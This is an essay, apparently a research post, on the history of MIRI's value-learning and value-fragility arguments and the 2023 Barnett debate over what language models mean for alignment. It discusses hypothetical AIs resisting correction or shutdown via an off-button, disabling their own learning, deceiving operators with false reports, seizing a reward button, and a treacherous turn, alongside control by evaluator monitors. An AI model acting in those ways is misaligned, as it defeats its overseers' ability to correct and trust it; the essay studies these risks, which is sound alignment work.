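Two people had a similar disagreement online in 2020, after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. One of them wrote that the argument for the fragility of value had never relied on an AI being unable to understand human values. The other replied by citing Bostrom's timing dilemma from chapter 12, where he says an unintelligent agent "might lack the capability to understand or even represent any humanly meaningful value".

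This quotation would have supported Pressman's conclusion far better than the one he chose, because it is explicitly about a machine that is not yet superintelligent. But it still doesn't establish that conclusion, because Bostrom says only that the agent "might" lack the ability, and he doesn't say for how long.

The second person predicted that a later model in the GPT series would be able to represent human values and wouldn't resist changes to its motivation. They didn't claim that GPT-3 already understood those values. The first person answered that a system like GPT-3 doesn't resist because it has no motivation to change. People had long discussed "tool AI" of this kind, which doesn't pursue goals by default. On this view, fragility is about getting an agent of any level of intelligence to act in ways that preserve human values. Modelling those values is a prediction task, and succeeding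 at it doesn't mean succeeding at getting an agent to act on them, which is more like a reinforcement learning task.

The reply was that anyone who could solve the prediction task could probably use the solution as the reward for a reinforcement learner. This is nearly the same as Pressman's third premise, but "probably" makes it easier to defend.

Reward models put this idea into practice, and they work well enough until developers optimize too hard for a high score. A better predictor should withstand more optimization, and language models are far better predictors now than they were in 2020. Neither side of the exchange said how good a predictor would have to be before a superintelligence could safely search for whatever scored highest.

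## MIRI's papers and talks on value learning (2015 to 2017)

Bostrom had left value learning as a research programme, and in early 2015 MIRI published a technical report on it, Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*. Soares imagines a superintelligence that has to find a way to cure cancer without harming the patient. The goal doesn't forbid stealing resources, kidnapping test subjects or spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere. The system's makers presumably didn't want any of this, but they left that out of the goal.

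Soares concludes that a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended won't necessarily act on it, so they must also build it to pursue what they intended. He compares such a system to people, who know that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction but don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. He also concludes that human intentions are too complex, and depend too much on culture and context, for anyone to write out, so the system will have to learn them. He writes that even to do simple tasks safely, a superintelligence must learn in detail what people value and "be motivated by this knowledge".

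*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), MIRI's technical research agenda, makes the same two points with the same examples. It lists three challenges: creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, formally specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Solving one doesn't solve the others. For example, a cleaning robot that reliably maximised clear surface and let its owner reprogram it at any time would still throw away her notes until she reprogrammed it.

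### Goals that are too simple

Soares first addresses the hope that a simple goal will be enough. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that a machine would be curious and creative if it looked for data that it could learn to compress in new ways. Soares thinks the machine would find an easier way to meet this goal. It could build a device that encrypts very regular data, so that the data look random, and then reveals the key. The machine could then compress what had looked like noise, which is what the goal rewards, without having discovered anything.

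Soares makes a similar point about Hibbard's plan, which doesn't account for the size or moral worth of whatever smiles. A machine would make the smiling figures tiny to fit in more of them, and tiny figures are the least likely to feel anything. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that an optimiser will often set the variables missing from its goal to extreme values.

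Even a simple program can find a solution its makers never considered. In 2002, Bird and Layzell described an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to design an oscillating circuit. Instead, it used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. In a simulation with only the features people thought relevant, it would have had to design a real oscillator.

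Soares hopes a system could learn values the way programs learn to recognise cats. Unlike those programs, a value learner has to classify whole outcomes, and it acts on the results.

### Training data that leave the goal open

Soares repeats Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a system can learn the wrong rule from correct examples. In Soares's version, the system learns from examples of happy and suffering people, then builds animatronic dolls that imitate happiness. The programmers might never have thought to include such dolls in the examples and rate them low.

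As a possible remedy, Soares suggests that the system could look for features that the training data don't settle and ask people about them. But it needs some way of choosing its questions. He imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and doesn't ask whether people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest.

People find it obvious that brains matter more than breezes, and Soares thinks that a system with a good enough model of human beings "may already have the data needed" to work this out. He writes that the difficulty would be getting the system to use that information in exactly the right way. In 2015, then, he was considering a machine that could predict our answers but didn't have our values as its goal. A language model could probably rank questions about which features matter sensibly today, which makes this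 obstacle look smaller than it did then, at least for features people have written about.

### A goal in terms the AI no longer uses

Soares's other main obstacle would arise even if the training data were perfect. His example is an AI that programmers train to produce diamond. They rate each outcome by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and write a tool that finds atoms in the AI's model of the world. If the AI then adopts a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may find no atoms in the new model.

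If the AI is 99.9 per cent confident in the new theory, every outcome scores zero in 99.9 per cent of the worlds it considers. Its choices then depend entirely on the other 0.1 per cent, where fundamental carbon atoms might still exist, so it stops making diamonds and acts on a theory it considers almost certainly false.

MIRI called this the ontology identification problem. An ontology here is the set of basic things in a model of the world. The AI might know that its makers would count a nucleus with six protons as carbon, but its goal doesn't depend on that knowledge. Human values should be harder to carry over than diamond, because nobody has defined a person or a friendship in terms of atoms.

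### Doing what people mean

Soares also considers a design he calls "do what I mean", which relies directly on the AI's knowledge of people. Programmers mark part of the AI's world model as the model of its operator. They add rules for extracting the operator's preferences from that model and make the AI rate outcomes by those preferences. This is close to Davis's earlier proposal, but Soares tries to work out what the instruction would require inside the machine.

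Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone is trying to maximise from how they behave. The versions available at the time inferred only goals about what the person observes. Soares argues against this with the example of an operator whose friend has to go into hiding. The AI could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon him somewhere dangerous, report that he is safe, and use the resources saved to benefit the operator. If the operator believes the report, she may prefer what she observes in the second case, even though the truth would horrify her.

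The AI might also alter the operator to make her easier to satisfy, a problem Hibbard had conceded in his own design. Programmers can't simply forbid the AI to affect her, because even asking her a question affects her a little.

A flawed learner may also have a reason to stop learning. Suppose it currently rates a world of animatronic dolls at 100 and a world of happy people at 60, and predicts that more training data would lead it to choose the people. By its current ratings, that choice would be 40 points worse, so it has a reason to delete the part of itself that learns. Bostrom's value learner avoids this problem in principle, but Soares and Fallenstein warn that such an agent would still resist correction if its programmers found a flaw in the framework that governs how it learns.

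### The extra information in a goal

*The Value Loading Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2015), a short essay for Edge, explains why knowing about human values is different from having them, even if both require the same information. It starts from David Hume's observation that statements about what is don't by themselves yield statements about what ought to be. In modern terms, Yudkowsky writes, a utility function contains information that isn't in an agent's beliefs.

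He compares a galaxy full of strange and mostly happy minds with one in which most of the matter has become paperclips. Two agents could agree on every fact about both futures and still rank them in opposite orders. A step in each agent's program determines the ranking, and someone could build a nearly identical agent with that step reversed. Learning about the world supplies only an agent's beliefs, which helps answer the commenter who doubted that the complexity of human values could be a point about wanting.

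In the essay, Yudkowsky defines the value-loading problem as building superintelligences that *want* good outcomes. To explain why this is difficult, he returns to the machine that learns from smiling people and ends up making molecular smiley faces. Its makers succeeded in giving it a goal, but it learned the wrong one from their examples, so the difficulty here is not the problem of motivation that his definition suggests.

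### One strawberry

Yudkowsky expects trouble even when the values are simple. In the abstract of a talk at Stanford, *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks whether someone who could formally specify a powerful agent's preferences could get it to "safely move one strawberry onto a plate". I read this as a question about specification rather than motivation, in which Yudkowsky assumes that the agent will have whatever preferences the programmer writes and leaves open whether anyone knows which ones to write.

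MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of the talk, includes several failed attempts. One subtracts points for every part of the world the agent disturbs. This seems to work until the agent learns Newton's law of gravitation and realises that moving anything affects everything else slightly. Every action then carries the same penalty, so the penalty no longer influences what the agent does. The programmers might instead measure how far each particle moves, but an agent that cured someone's cancer while affecting the world as little as possible might make sure the patient died anyway.

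Another attempt is to add a button that suspends the agent. Yudkowsky supposes that the agent scores 1 for filling a cauldron while the button is off, and 1 for suspending itself once someone has pressed it. If it has a 90 per cent chance of filling the cauldron and is certain it can suspend itself, its expected score is 0.9 with the button off and 1 with the button on. An agent that understands its programmers will therefore try to provoke them into pressing the button. If it is less likely to succeed at suspending itself than at filling the cauldron, it will try to stop them from pressing it.

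The programmers could add a correction, θ, to the score for suspension, so that the agent expects the same score either way:

θ = (best expected score for filling the cauldron) − (best expected score for suspending).

In the example, θ is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so suspension is now worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The agent no longer has any reason to provoke or prevent a press. But if it disconnects the button, it has no chance of suspending itself when someone presses it. The best score for suspending then falls to 0 and θ rises to 0.9. The agent still expects 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, so it has no reason to keep the button working.

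Yudkowsky called this an open problem. The intended behaviour can be described in one sentence, but he couldn't find a utility function that produced it. The complexity of human values therefore can't be the only thing that makes specification difficult in these texts.

### The enchanted broom

Soares used the same cauldron in a talk at Google, and MIRI published the edited transcript, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, in 2017. The cauldron comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water for him and the broom floods the room. Soares imagines that Mickey has programmed the broom to choose actions with a high expected score, where a full cauldron scores 1 and an empty one scores 0.

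Mickey cares about much more than that. In Soares's version, a flooded workshop takes 10 points off Mickey's score and someone's death takes off a million, while a funny result adds 0.2. Suppose the broom is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full, and more water would raise this to 99.99 per cent but flood the workshop. Adding the water would raise the broom's expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999 but lower Mickey's from 0.999 to about −8.8, even if he finds the flood funny.

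Soares blames the flood partly on the terms missing from the broom's objective and partly on the way it maximises. Filling one cauldron looks like a modest task, but no amount of effort makes success completely certain, so the broom always has a reason to do more. If Mickey added only the penalty for flooding, the broom would look for some other way to gain the last fraction of a per cent of certainty.

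In a note to the talk, Soares considers the reply that Mickey could just explain what he wants, since an advanced AI will understand ordinary language. He answers, much as Bensinger had, that understanding people needn't change the system's objective. The system might do what people mean for a while because that happens to serve its objective, but nobody could be sure that it would continue as it found new options.

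### The critical work

A diagram in the talk distinguishes between learning an objective from people and connecting that objective to the part of the system that searches for actions. Soares calls this part "sorta-argmax" because a real machine can't check every action to find the best one. He says "the critical work is mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and in making sure that the search "is correctly hooked up to the resultant objective function".

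The second task would hardly exist if an AI had a goal slot, but Soares expects it to be difficult and uses human evolution to explain why. Natural selection selected brains strictly for genetic fitness, yet people came to care about love, justice, beauty and good food, which had only correlated with fitness in the environments where our ancestors lived. In 2015 he had used contraceptives to show that people can understand what evolution "intended" without caring about it. Here he uses them to show that a process can select consistently for one goal and produce a mind that has others.

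Soares expects the same if engineers use gradient descent, which improves a system by many small adjustments, on a system whose inner workings they don't understand. The system's goal will probably match theirs closely in training but depart from it sharply when the system has new options. Bensinger had hardly discussed this possibility in 2013, that the makers could choose the right standard and the machine could still pursue something else. Soares thinks the most important part of the problem is being able to look inside a system and check which goal it has.

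The comparison with evolution isn't proof, because natural selection couldn't inspect a brain, communicate a goal or stop halfway to correct the result, and engineers can do at least some of that.

### Specification and motivation in MIRI's terms

The strongest evidence that MIRI treated specification as a problem in its own right comes from the names it used. Yudkowsky's short Arbital entry *Value identification problem* defines value identification as the part of alignment that deals with "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and distinguishing them from other outcomes. He gives the complexity of value as a central difficulty, and Barnett later took the term "value identification" from him. Taylor (2016), in another MIRI agenda, puts much of the danger in specification, writing that many of the dangers described in *Superintelligence* would be less serious if people could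 codify a goal such as curing Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic".

The names overlap, though. Soares and Fallenstein put the argument about contraceptives, which concerns motivation, in a section headed "Value Specification". An earlier version of the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called that section "The Value Learning Problem". Soares and Fallenstein discuss ontology identification mainly as part of building reliable agents, while Yudkowsky lists it under value identification. Both classifications are reasonable, because the diamond-maker's goal fails where a description has to connect with the world the agent acts in.

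For MIRI's agenda, Soares and Fallenstein chose topics on which they thought people could make progress at the time. Four of the six topics concern reliable agents and only one concerns values. They say that reliability offered the most topics of this kind, so the amount of research doesn't show which part MIRI thought was harder.

In 2017 Soares called it hopeless to write out everything we value by hand, but plausible that people could specify a system that learns it. A description of such a system might be far shorter than a description of the values it learns. He added that the better the learning process is, the less exactly people have to state what they want. Programmers would still have to design a process that learns the right values and make sure that the search for actions uses them. Soares called this last step "an important and difficult challenge in its own right".

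## The 2023 claim that the texts named two hard problems, and the replies

By October 2023, people had been arguing for months about whether GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions should make MIRI more optimistic. According to Barnett, critics kept saying that MIRI had expected AI to lack common sense, and MIRI's defenders replied that the worry had always been whether an AI would care. He argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI had named two hard problems, and that both sides were overlooking the one GPT-4 is most relevant to.

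### Barnett's argument

Barnett's argument has five steps:

1. MIRI never thought that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.
2. MIRI did think it would be hard to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, accurately enough for a machine to optimise it safely.
3. MIRI also thought it would be hard to make an AI care about maximising that function.
4. GPT-4 can tell people which outcomes are good nearly as well as an average person can, in plain text that anyone can read.
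5. So the problem in step 2 has turned out easier than MIRI expected, and MIRI should be more optimistic about alignment than it was.

Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. When a commenter seemed to think he was calling alignment easy, he replied that the hard part, making an AI care, was still unsolved. He thought a complete solution would probably require understanding how neural networks work internally, and that researchers weren't close to that.

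He says GPT-4 is probably on the way to an adequate solution to step 2, meaning one about as good as human judgement, but he doesn't say it has reached one. He expected later models that handle images as well as text to reach that level, and offered to bet against anyone who doubted it. People could then ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the value function.

For step 2, he relies mostly on MIRI's papers and talks from 2015 to 2017. He also quotes an Arbital entry, which he assumes Yudkowsky wrote, on "the problem of fully updated deference". The entry describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and gives its true value, V. It adds that such a function "probably solves the whole problem", since a superintelligence would be good at working out the state of the universe. Programmers might not need to write V directly,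 because a much shorter function could work V out from the available evidence. But the entry says that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for such a function.

This is good evidence that MIRI regarded the function as both important and missing, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 comes close to supplying it. The entry's function takes a physical description of the universe as input, while GPT-4 takes a description in words, so someone has already decided which facts to mention. If a plan cures a disease but also makes everyone infertile, and the description omits the infertility, even a good judge of the description will approve the plan.

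Step 4 combines two kinds of evidence. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers about what is good, and it usually does what a user meant. One commenter thought Barnett relied too much on the answers, because the behaviour was stronger evidence. A year later, Barnett himself put the behaviour first. That makes his case against the old stories more persuasive, since the problem with Mickey's broom was its behaviour. But it also brings him closer to the question of motivation, which he had tried to leave aside.

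### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that at no time since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that anyone whose close reading suggested otherwise should start again. Barnett objected that he had never attributed that view to Yudkowsky, and he was right, since the essay denies doing so more than once.

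One argument in Yudkowsky's comment does bear on the essay. He says, as in his 2024 note on the wishes essay, that the complexity lies in what people have to get into the AI's preferences. This complexity makes an already shaky process more dangerous than it would be if they had to get in only a single bit of information. A good predictive model helps a little, because the values have to get into the AI somehow before they can become its preferences. He compares this help to smooth ball-bearings in a perpetual motion machine. They reduce friction, but friction isn't the main reason such machines don't work.

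Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations and pointed out that the Arbital page on value identification is a three-sentence stub, and that "pinpointing" outcomes to an agent could refer to either its beliefs or its goals. Barnett then restated his claim as one about an explicit function that people could consult. Bensinger said he now saw why this differed from an AI being good at language, but he still didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function "an important part of the alignment problem".

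That is hard to reconcile with the texts. In 2017, Soares called designing a value learning process half of the critical work, and Taylor blamed many of the dangers in Bostrom's book on people's inability to codify a goal. Bensinger may be right that neither wanted a function that merely answers questions, but both clearly thought that people lacked a safe goal to give a machine and that this was a large part of the problem.

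Soares thought Barnett had misunderstood him. He pointed to the abstract of his paper on value learning, where he had warned that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He suspected the confusion came from phrases about directing an AI towards value, which people can also read to mean that programmers must write the concept of value by hand.

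Soares's reply nevertheless supports Barnett on the history. Soares accepts that choosing something worth optimising is a real problem, but he puts it at less than 20 per cent of the total. Most of the rest, in his view, is how to direct an AI at any chosen target. He explains that when he wanted to persuade people that the choice of goal was a problem, he usually began with the fragility of value because most audiences needed to hear that first. People who learned about alignment from such explanations would naturally have thought the choice of goal was a bigger part of the problem than Soares did.

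If this estimate is right, Barnett's conclusion matters less than it seems to. Suppose choosing the goal is 20 per cent of the problem and language models have solved half of that part. Then 90 per cent of the whole problem remains.

Soares also recalled telling people at an AI company, in late 2021 or early 2022, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. The prediction shows that GPT-4 didn't surprise him, but he made it after GPT-3 became available in 2020, so it is little evidence of what he expected in 2015. Another commenter, Martin Randall, made much the same point about the dates.

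### Whether human-level judgement was the standard

Barnett expected MIRI to reply that human-level judgement was never good enough, and he thought that unreasonable.

Soares did reply along these lines, although he denied that anyone needed an AI with superhuman ethics. He argued that the hard part of specifying values is picking out a concept that stays good when a powerful machine optimises for it, and that nobody can do this by answering a series of moral dilemmas as well as a person does. In his example, Alice is in labour and the car that should take her to hospital has a flat tyre. He didn't count knowing to call an ambulance as the hard part.

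Barnett thought this understated how much GPT-4 knows about morality. He argued that if ordinary people can pick out such concepts, GPT-4 nearly can too, and he asked for an example of something people could do that models still couldn't do by 2028. Soares answered that ordinary people can't pick out these concepts either, at least not directly and in a form that a superintelligence could use. He said sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by giving the machine a way to find out what is valuable instead of a description of it.

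Soares offered a prediction but warned that it was only loosely related to the ability in question. He imagined training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to propose anything like coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. This would test whether a model can do original philosophy. Most people would fail too, so a model's failure wouldn't show that it judges values worse than they do.

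Another participant held MIRI to a stricter standard than Soares did. This participant was asked whether a very moral and intelligent person who became godlike would destroy the world, and answered "probably yes". The participant reasoned that being a good neighbour doesn't make someone a good judge or general, and that people have thought very little about how to be a good emperor of everything.

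Someone objected that MIRI's defenders were arguing for a very high standard but illustrating it with an example in which a machine blows up someone's mother. The objection is fair, because people can see what is wrong with the explosion without a theory of ideal government. Barnett added that Yudkowsky had said alignment was lethally difficult even without aiming for perfect goals, and had favoured enhancing human intelligence before building general AI. Enhanced humans would presumably start with ordinary human morals.

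Another respondent doubted that moral standards were the issue at all. This respondent would have been satisfied with an AI that thought about nothing outside one room, built the technology to copy human brains into computers, and then shut itself down. Such an AI wouldn't need to answer any hard moral question, but its makers would still have to get it to pursue that task and keep it from doing anything disastrous in the process.

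### A good adviser and a safe target

Soares distinguished between a person who steers the future and a concept taken from that person's head. He suspected that some people, copied into computers and given time to reflect, could make a wonderful future. But he expected a bad result if researchers used the best neuroscience to extract what they hoped was a person's concept of value and a powerful machine pursued it. He expected the same if the machine pursued GPT-4's concept of what is moral. An extracted concept only scores plans and lacks a person's ability to notice that a plan has become strange and reconsider it.

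This is why human-level judgement can be adequate for advice but inadequate as a goal. Suppose a model seriously overrates one plan in a million. Someone who asks it about ten plans a day for 80 years will ask about 292,000 plans, and will probably never come across an overrated one. A machine that searches ten billion plans will find about 10,000 overrated ones, and if it chooses the plan with the highest score, it will very likely choose one of them.

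One commenter explained MIRI's view in terms of what the model has learned. People's answers to moral questions aren't the same as their values, so a machine that optimises hard for favourable answers will eventually find ways to get them without doing anything people value. The same applies to answers about narrower goals, such as letting people correct the machine.

The experiments on reward models support this for chatbots. Barnett could accept these results and still think that developers can avoid the hard search. In 2024 he wrote that judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, and that developers could use tools without goals of their own to evaluate and monitor more capable models. The evaluator could then stay in control almost all the time. He thought Yudkowsky's pessimism about this was largely unwarranted.

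The commenter who had explained MIRI's view saw a difficulty with stopping at modest levels of optimisation. An AI slightly better than people will help to build its successor, which will help to build the next one, and the whole series may optimise very strongly for a flawed goal. If each generation has a 95 per cent chance (an invented figure) of passing on a good goal, the chance that the goal survives 20 generations is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. This calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes, which would be false if Barnett's evaluators work.

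The two sides disagree about how accurate an AI's answers must be on plans nobody has seen before, and about whether people can keep checking them. Neither side's case depends on whether GPT-4 can answer ordinary questions.

### Whether a short pointer makes the goal easier to instil

Barnett also replied to Yudkowsky's point about complicated preferences. He argued that if people have a function that rates outcomes, the AI only needs to care about maximising that function's output, rather than acquire all of human value piece by piece, and that this goal can be stated briefly.

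Linch, a commenter whose summary Barnett largely endorsed, imagined someone in 2000 learning that a 100-line Python program could specify human values perfectly. That person should conclude that values aren't so complex after all. If someone also knew how to make an AI care about a chosen target, they could train a superintelligence to optimise for the program's output. Another commenter reduced the idea to code that calls GPT to ask what is good, and Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary of his side.

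A commenter on Barnett's essay replied that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good. That program is short too, and nobody thinks it solves part of alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone lacks context, thinks slowly and can't advise on every decision, while a language model built into an AI could share the AI's information and keep up with it. These advantages make the model a far better adviser than the stranger, but they don't motivate the AI to follow its advice.

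When Barnett repeated the argument under the wishes essay in October 2024, Yudkowsky granted that a perfect evaluator might simplify some approaches. He said those approaches would still be too hard, because nobody knows how to point an AI at anything. He also denied that people can just connect a function to an AI, since the function has to exist physically, for example as a person pressing a button. The AI could investigate what controls the button and decide that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, satisfies the goal.

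Barnett replied that the difficulty of making an AI care didn't refute his narrower point, that specifying what the AI should care about had become easier. Yudkowsky objected to dividing the problem that way, because other people had invented the distinction between "outer" and "inner" alignment years after he wrote the essay. He was right that the terms came later, but Soares had drawn much the same distinction in his 2017 diagram.

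A commenter tried to explain Yudkowsky's point with an analogy from biology. Alice wants to grow meat in vats and needs a cow cell with about 500 particular gene variants. Bob tells her that a new paper gives a formula for scoring any genome, so her target is now very simple. Alice agrees that she knows what to put in the genome, but she has no way to put it there. The cells in her laboratory won't acquire 500 variants by luck just because a short program can recognise them.

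The analogy fits an AI whose makers can't use what it knows to shape what it pursues. Another commenter objected that this was the situation when Yudkowsky wrote his early essays, but that researchers now have several plausible plans for using a model's own concepts to set its goals. Nobody knows yet whether these methods are precise enough.

Some arithmetic shows what complexity adds to the difficulty. Suppose a goal takes N bits to specify, and its makers have no influence over which goal an AI acquires. The chance of getting the right one by luck is roughly

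P = 1 / 2^N.

If the makers have no control, even a goal of only 100 bits has a chance of about one in 10³⁰, so the complexity of value hardly matters. One participant made this objection to an argument in Yudkowsky's defence. Complexity does matter when the makers have partial control. If they can fix 90 bits, the 100-bit goal has a chance of one in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, while a goal of a million bits still has almost no chance. Barnett's pointer could therefore make a very large difference if the makers have some way to install it.

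A trained AI might also be more likely to acquire goals that can be stated briefly in terms of what it already knows. A commenter proposed measuring a goal g by its complexity given the AI's model of the world, M, written K(g | M). Suppose the chance of acquiring a goal is proportional to 2^(−K(g | M)). With invented numbers, the goal "what people value" might take 30 extra bits to state, because the AI already has the concept. But if "what people will rate highly" takes only 20, the AI is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to acquire that goal. The two goals may produce identical behaviour throughout training, so a short description of human values helps only if no goal with a shorter description passes the same tests.

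### Why training corrects beliefs more easily than goals

One commenter asked why it should be so much harder to make an AI pursue a target than recognise it, if the AI can already find the target when people ask. MIRI's side again answered that reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about other subjects too, and its failures will show. But an AI may predict the orbits of planets equally well whether or not it values human welfare.

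The commenter 1a3orn replied that training can penalise anything its designers choose to measure. If half the training examples reward an AI for acting well, it has as much reason to learn good behaviour as to learn facts. The corrections become finer as the AI improves. For example, an AI that learns never to lie can later learn that lying to Nazis hunting for someone is acceptable. 1a3orn also thought that training an AI not to throw coffee at the person who asked for it teaches something closely related to not killing everyone when asked for a cure for cancer.

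The reply gave the example of an AI trained to maximise diamonds. Suppose it comes to want as many digits of pi as possible and to believe that making diamonds is the best way to get them, perhaps because it has worked out what its programmers want. It makes diamonds throughout training and isn't penalised, because it behaves exactly like an AI that wants diamonds.

Both sides are partly right. Training can select between goals that lead to different behaviour, so it can respond to human morality, but it can't separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every case the designers try. The pi example doesn't show which of those two goals an AI would be more likely to acquire. That depends on how networks generalise, and the exchange leaves it open, since neither the short code for a pointer nor the number of possible goals settles it.

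### When language ability arrived

Barnett suspects that MIRI expected language ability to arrive too late. He cites Bensinger's concession about its timing, which Bensinger called an update to some of their models of AI.

Barnett also quotes a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky replied that he would have to try to remember the line. The writer had compared this with chess, where computers took only a few decades to get from making legal moves to beating grandmasters. The claim was therefore about how quickly one ability would follow another, and a commenter pointed out that a gap of a few decades would still fit it. The comment doesn't mention values or goals, but Yudkowsky's reply suggests that he expected little time between the two abilities.

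A commenter called Gallabytes went further and told Yudkowsky that he had very clearly considered the late arrival of AI understanding a major part of the problem. Bensinger replied that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would master language years before superintelligence, he was fairly sure Yudkowsky wouldn't have said this solved a major part of the problem. He argued that an expectation about timing isn't a claim about where the difficulty lies.

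Bensinger is right that the two problems are different. But the seed AI argument connects them, because it is much weaker if the understanding arrives early, though Yudkowsky himself might not have thought this mattered.

Bensinger asked how early language ability would help. Gallabytes suggested making an AI think in written text so that people can read its reasoning. MIRI had already started a project of that kind, and Bensinger agreed that the idea was worth pursuing, but he doubted that it solved a major part of the problem.

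Another reply on MIRI's side was that deep learning had been a large setback overall, because neural networks are so opaque, and that language models were a small improvement within that setback. This complicates Barnett's conclusion, because although deep learning made specification easier by giving machines a usable grasp of human values, nobody can read the goals of the machines it produced, so their motivation is harder to check.

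A later review of Barnett's essay described the change of view most plainly. According to the reviewer, people thought in 2007 that there was no safe way to get even a rough version of human values into a usable form. On that view, a superintelligence could do it but would kill everyone first. By 2023, the reviewer said, a model could do it and hadn't killed anyone. The reviewer found the defensive replies disappointing and thought people often forget they have changed their minds.

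Bensinger also conceded in the comments that MIRI's introduction to correctable AI should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment, the problem of making an AI acquire the intended goal. MIRI had left it out because it could explain where its attempts ran into trouble without discussing inner alignment. The omission probably explains some of the misreading on both sides, because people who learned from the examples of the broom and the button read about machines that already had whatever goal their programmers wrote.

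### The dispute since 2023

On 21 October 2023, sixteen days after Barnett's essay, Zack Davis published *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a LessWrong dialogue in which a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia, argue about what the success of language models implies for alignment. One reviewer of Barnett's essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought that the discussion under it had essentially failed to make progress, and that Zack Davis's dialogues did much better at refining the questions. The reviewer still called the essay extremely important, because people who know the field well should be able to say why some of them think alignment is very difficult and others think it is fairly easy.

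In January 2025 someone asked on LessWrong whether the "hidden complexity of wishes problem" was solved. The answer depends on which problem they meant. People no longer have to write out every judgement they would make about a rescue, because a language model can supply most of those judgements when asked. But people still don't know how to make a much more powerful machine act on those judgements in every situation it could reach.

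Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A page of its online supplement, *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, addresses the strongest reason for optimism about language models. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI trained on human writing may have short internal "words" for human concepts, and that those concepts may get mixed up with its drives. They add that some drives loosely related to human concepts might last until the AI becomes superintelligent. But they don't think a jumble of English words makes a good set of drives, and they describe caring in exactly the right way as "a narrow target".

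So in 2025 the argument no longer depends on programmers being unable to supply the concept. The machine may already have the concept, which may even influence its behaviour, but perhaps in slightly the wrong way. The argument now depends on the old claim that value is fragile to explain why a slight error would be disastrous. The supplement keeps that claim but applies it to the motives that training produces instead of the wording of a goal.

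*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions the first premise of the book's core argument because present-day AIs start by learning from a vast amount of human content, and so need to grasp very early what words like "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean. The essay grants that an AI can know what these words mean without being motivated by them, and cites Bensinger's title. But early understanding could still affect which motives develop. If an AI already has a concept of honesty when developers start rewarding honest answers, training may more easily attach a motive to that concept than build a stranger motive from nothing. The supplement would reply that a strange motive might still be close enough to the intended one to pass.

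### What a broken limit can show

Barnett's critics often say that a language model only predicts what people prefer and doesn't share those preferences. A commenter on his essay asked how they knew. Calling the model's good behaviour mere prediction is a finding about the model only if someone can say what they would observe if it did care.

In the ChatGPT conversations about psychosis medication, the model could state a limit but still crossed it. Such cases seem to offer some evidence against treating a model's answers as a record of its goals, because being able to state a limit doesn't guarantee keeping it.

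They don't show that the model is indifferent to everything the limit protects. It may not have recognised the psychosis, or a habit such as agreeing with the user may have outweighed its concern. People who sincerely value honesty also lie when embarrassed.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by questioning the model during the conversation. If it can't identify that the user seems to have psychosis, the failure was at least partly a failure to recognize the condition. If its answers state that the user seems to have psychosis and that such a person should keep taking the medication, but its next message encourages the user to stop, ignorance is a poor explanation. Even then, the test would show only that the limit had less influence than something else at that moment.

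Vojta Kovařík, who agreed with MIRI that prediction had never been the point, suggested in the comments on Barnett's essay that current models care about people's preferences and their own guardrails. He thought the problem is making powerful AIs care robustly. An AI would have to generalise correctly, not care too much about other things, and stay within its limits when people run it for a long time or push it much harder. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could make language models that no one can talk into breaking their rules, without adding separate filters to block bad requests and answers.

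That is a more useful test than asking a model to explain its rules. If a model passed, its limits would hold up when people try to break them. But passing wouldn't show whether the model cares about what the limits protect or keeps them because doing so serves some other goal for now, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.
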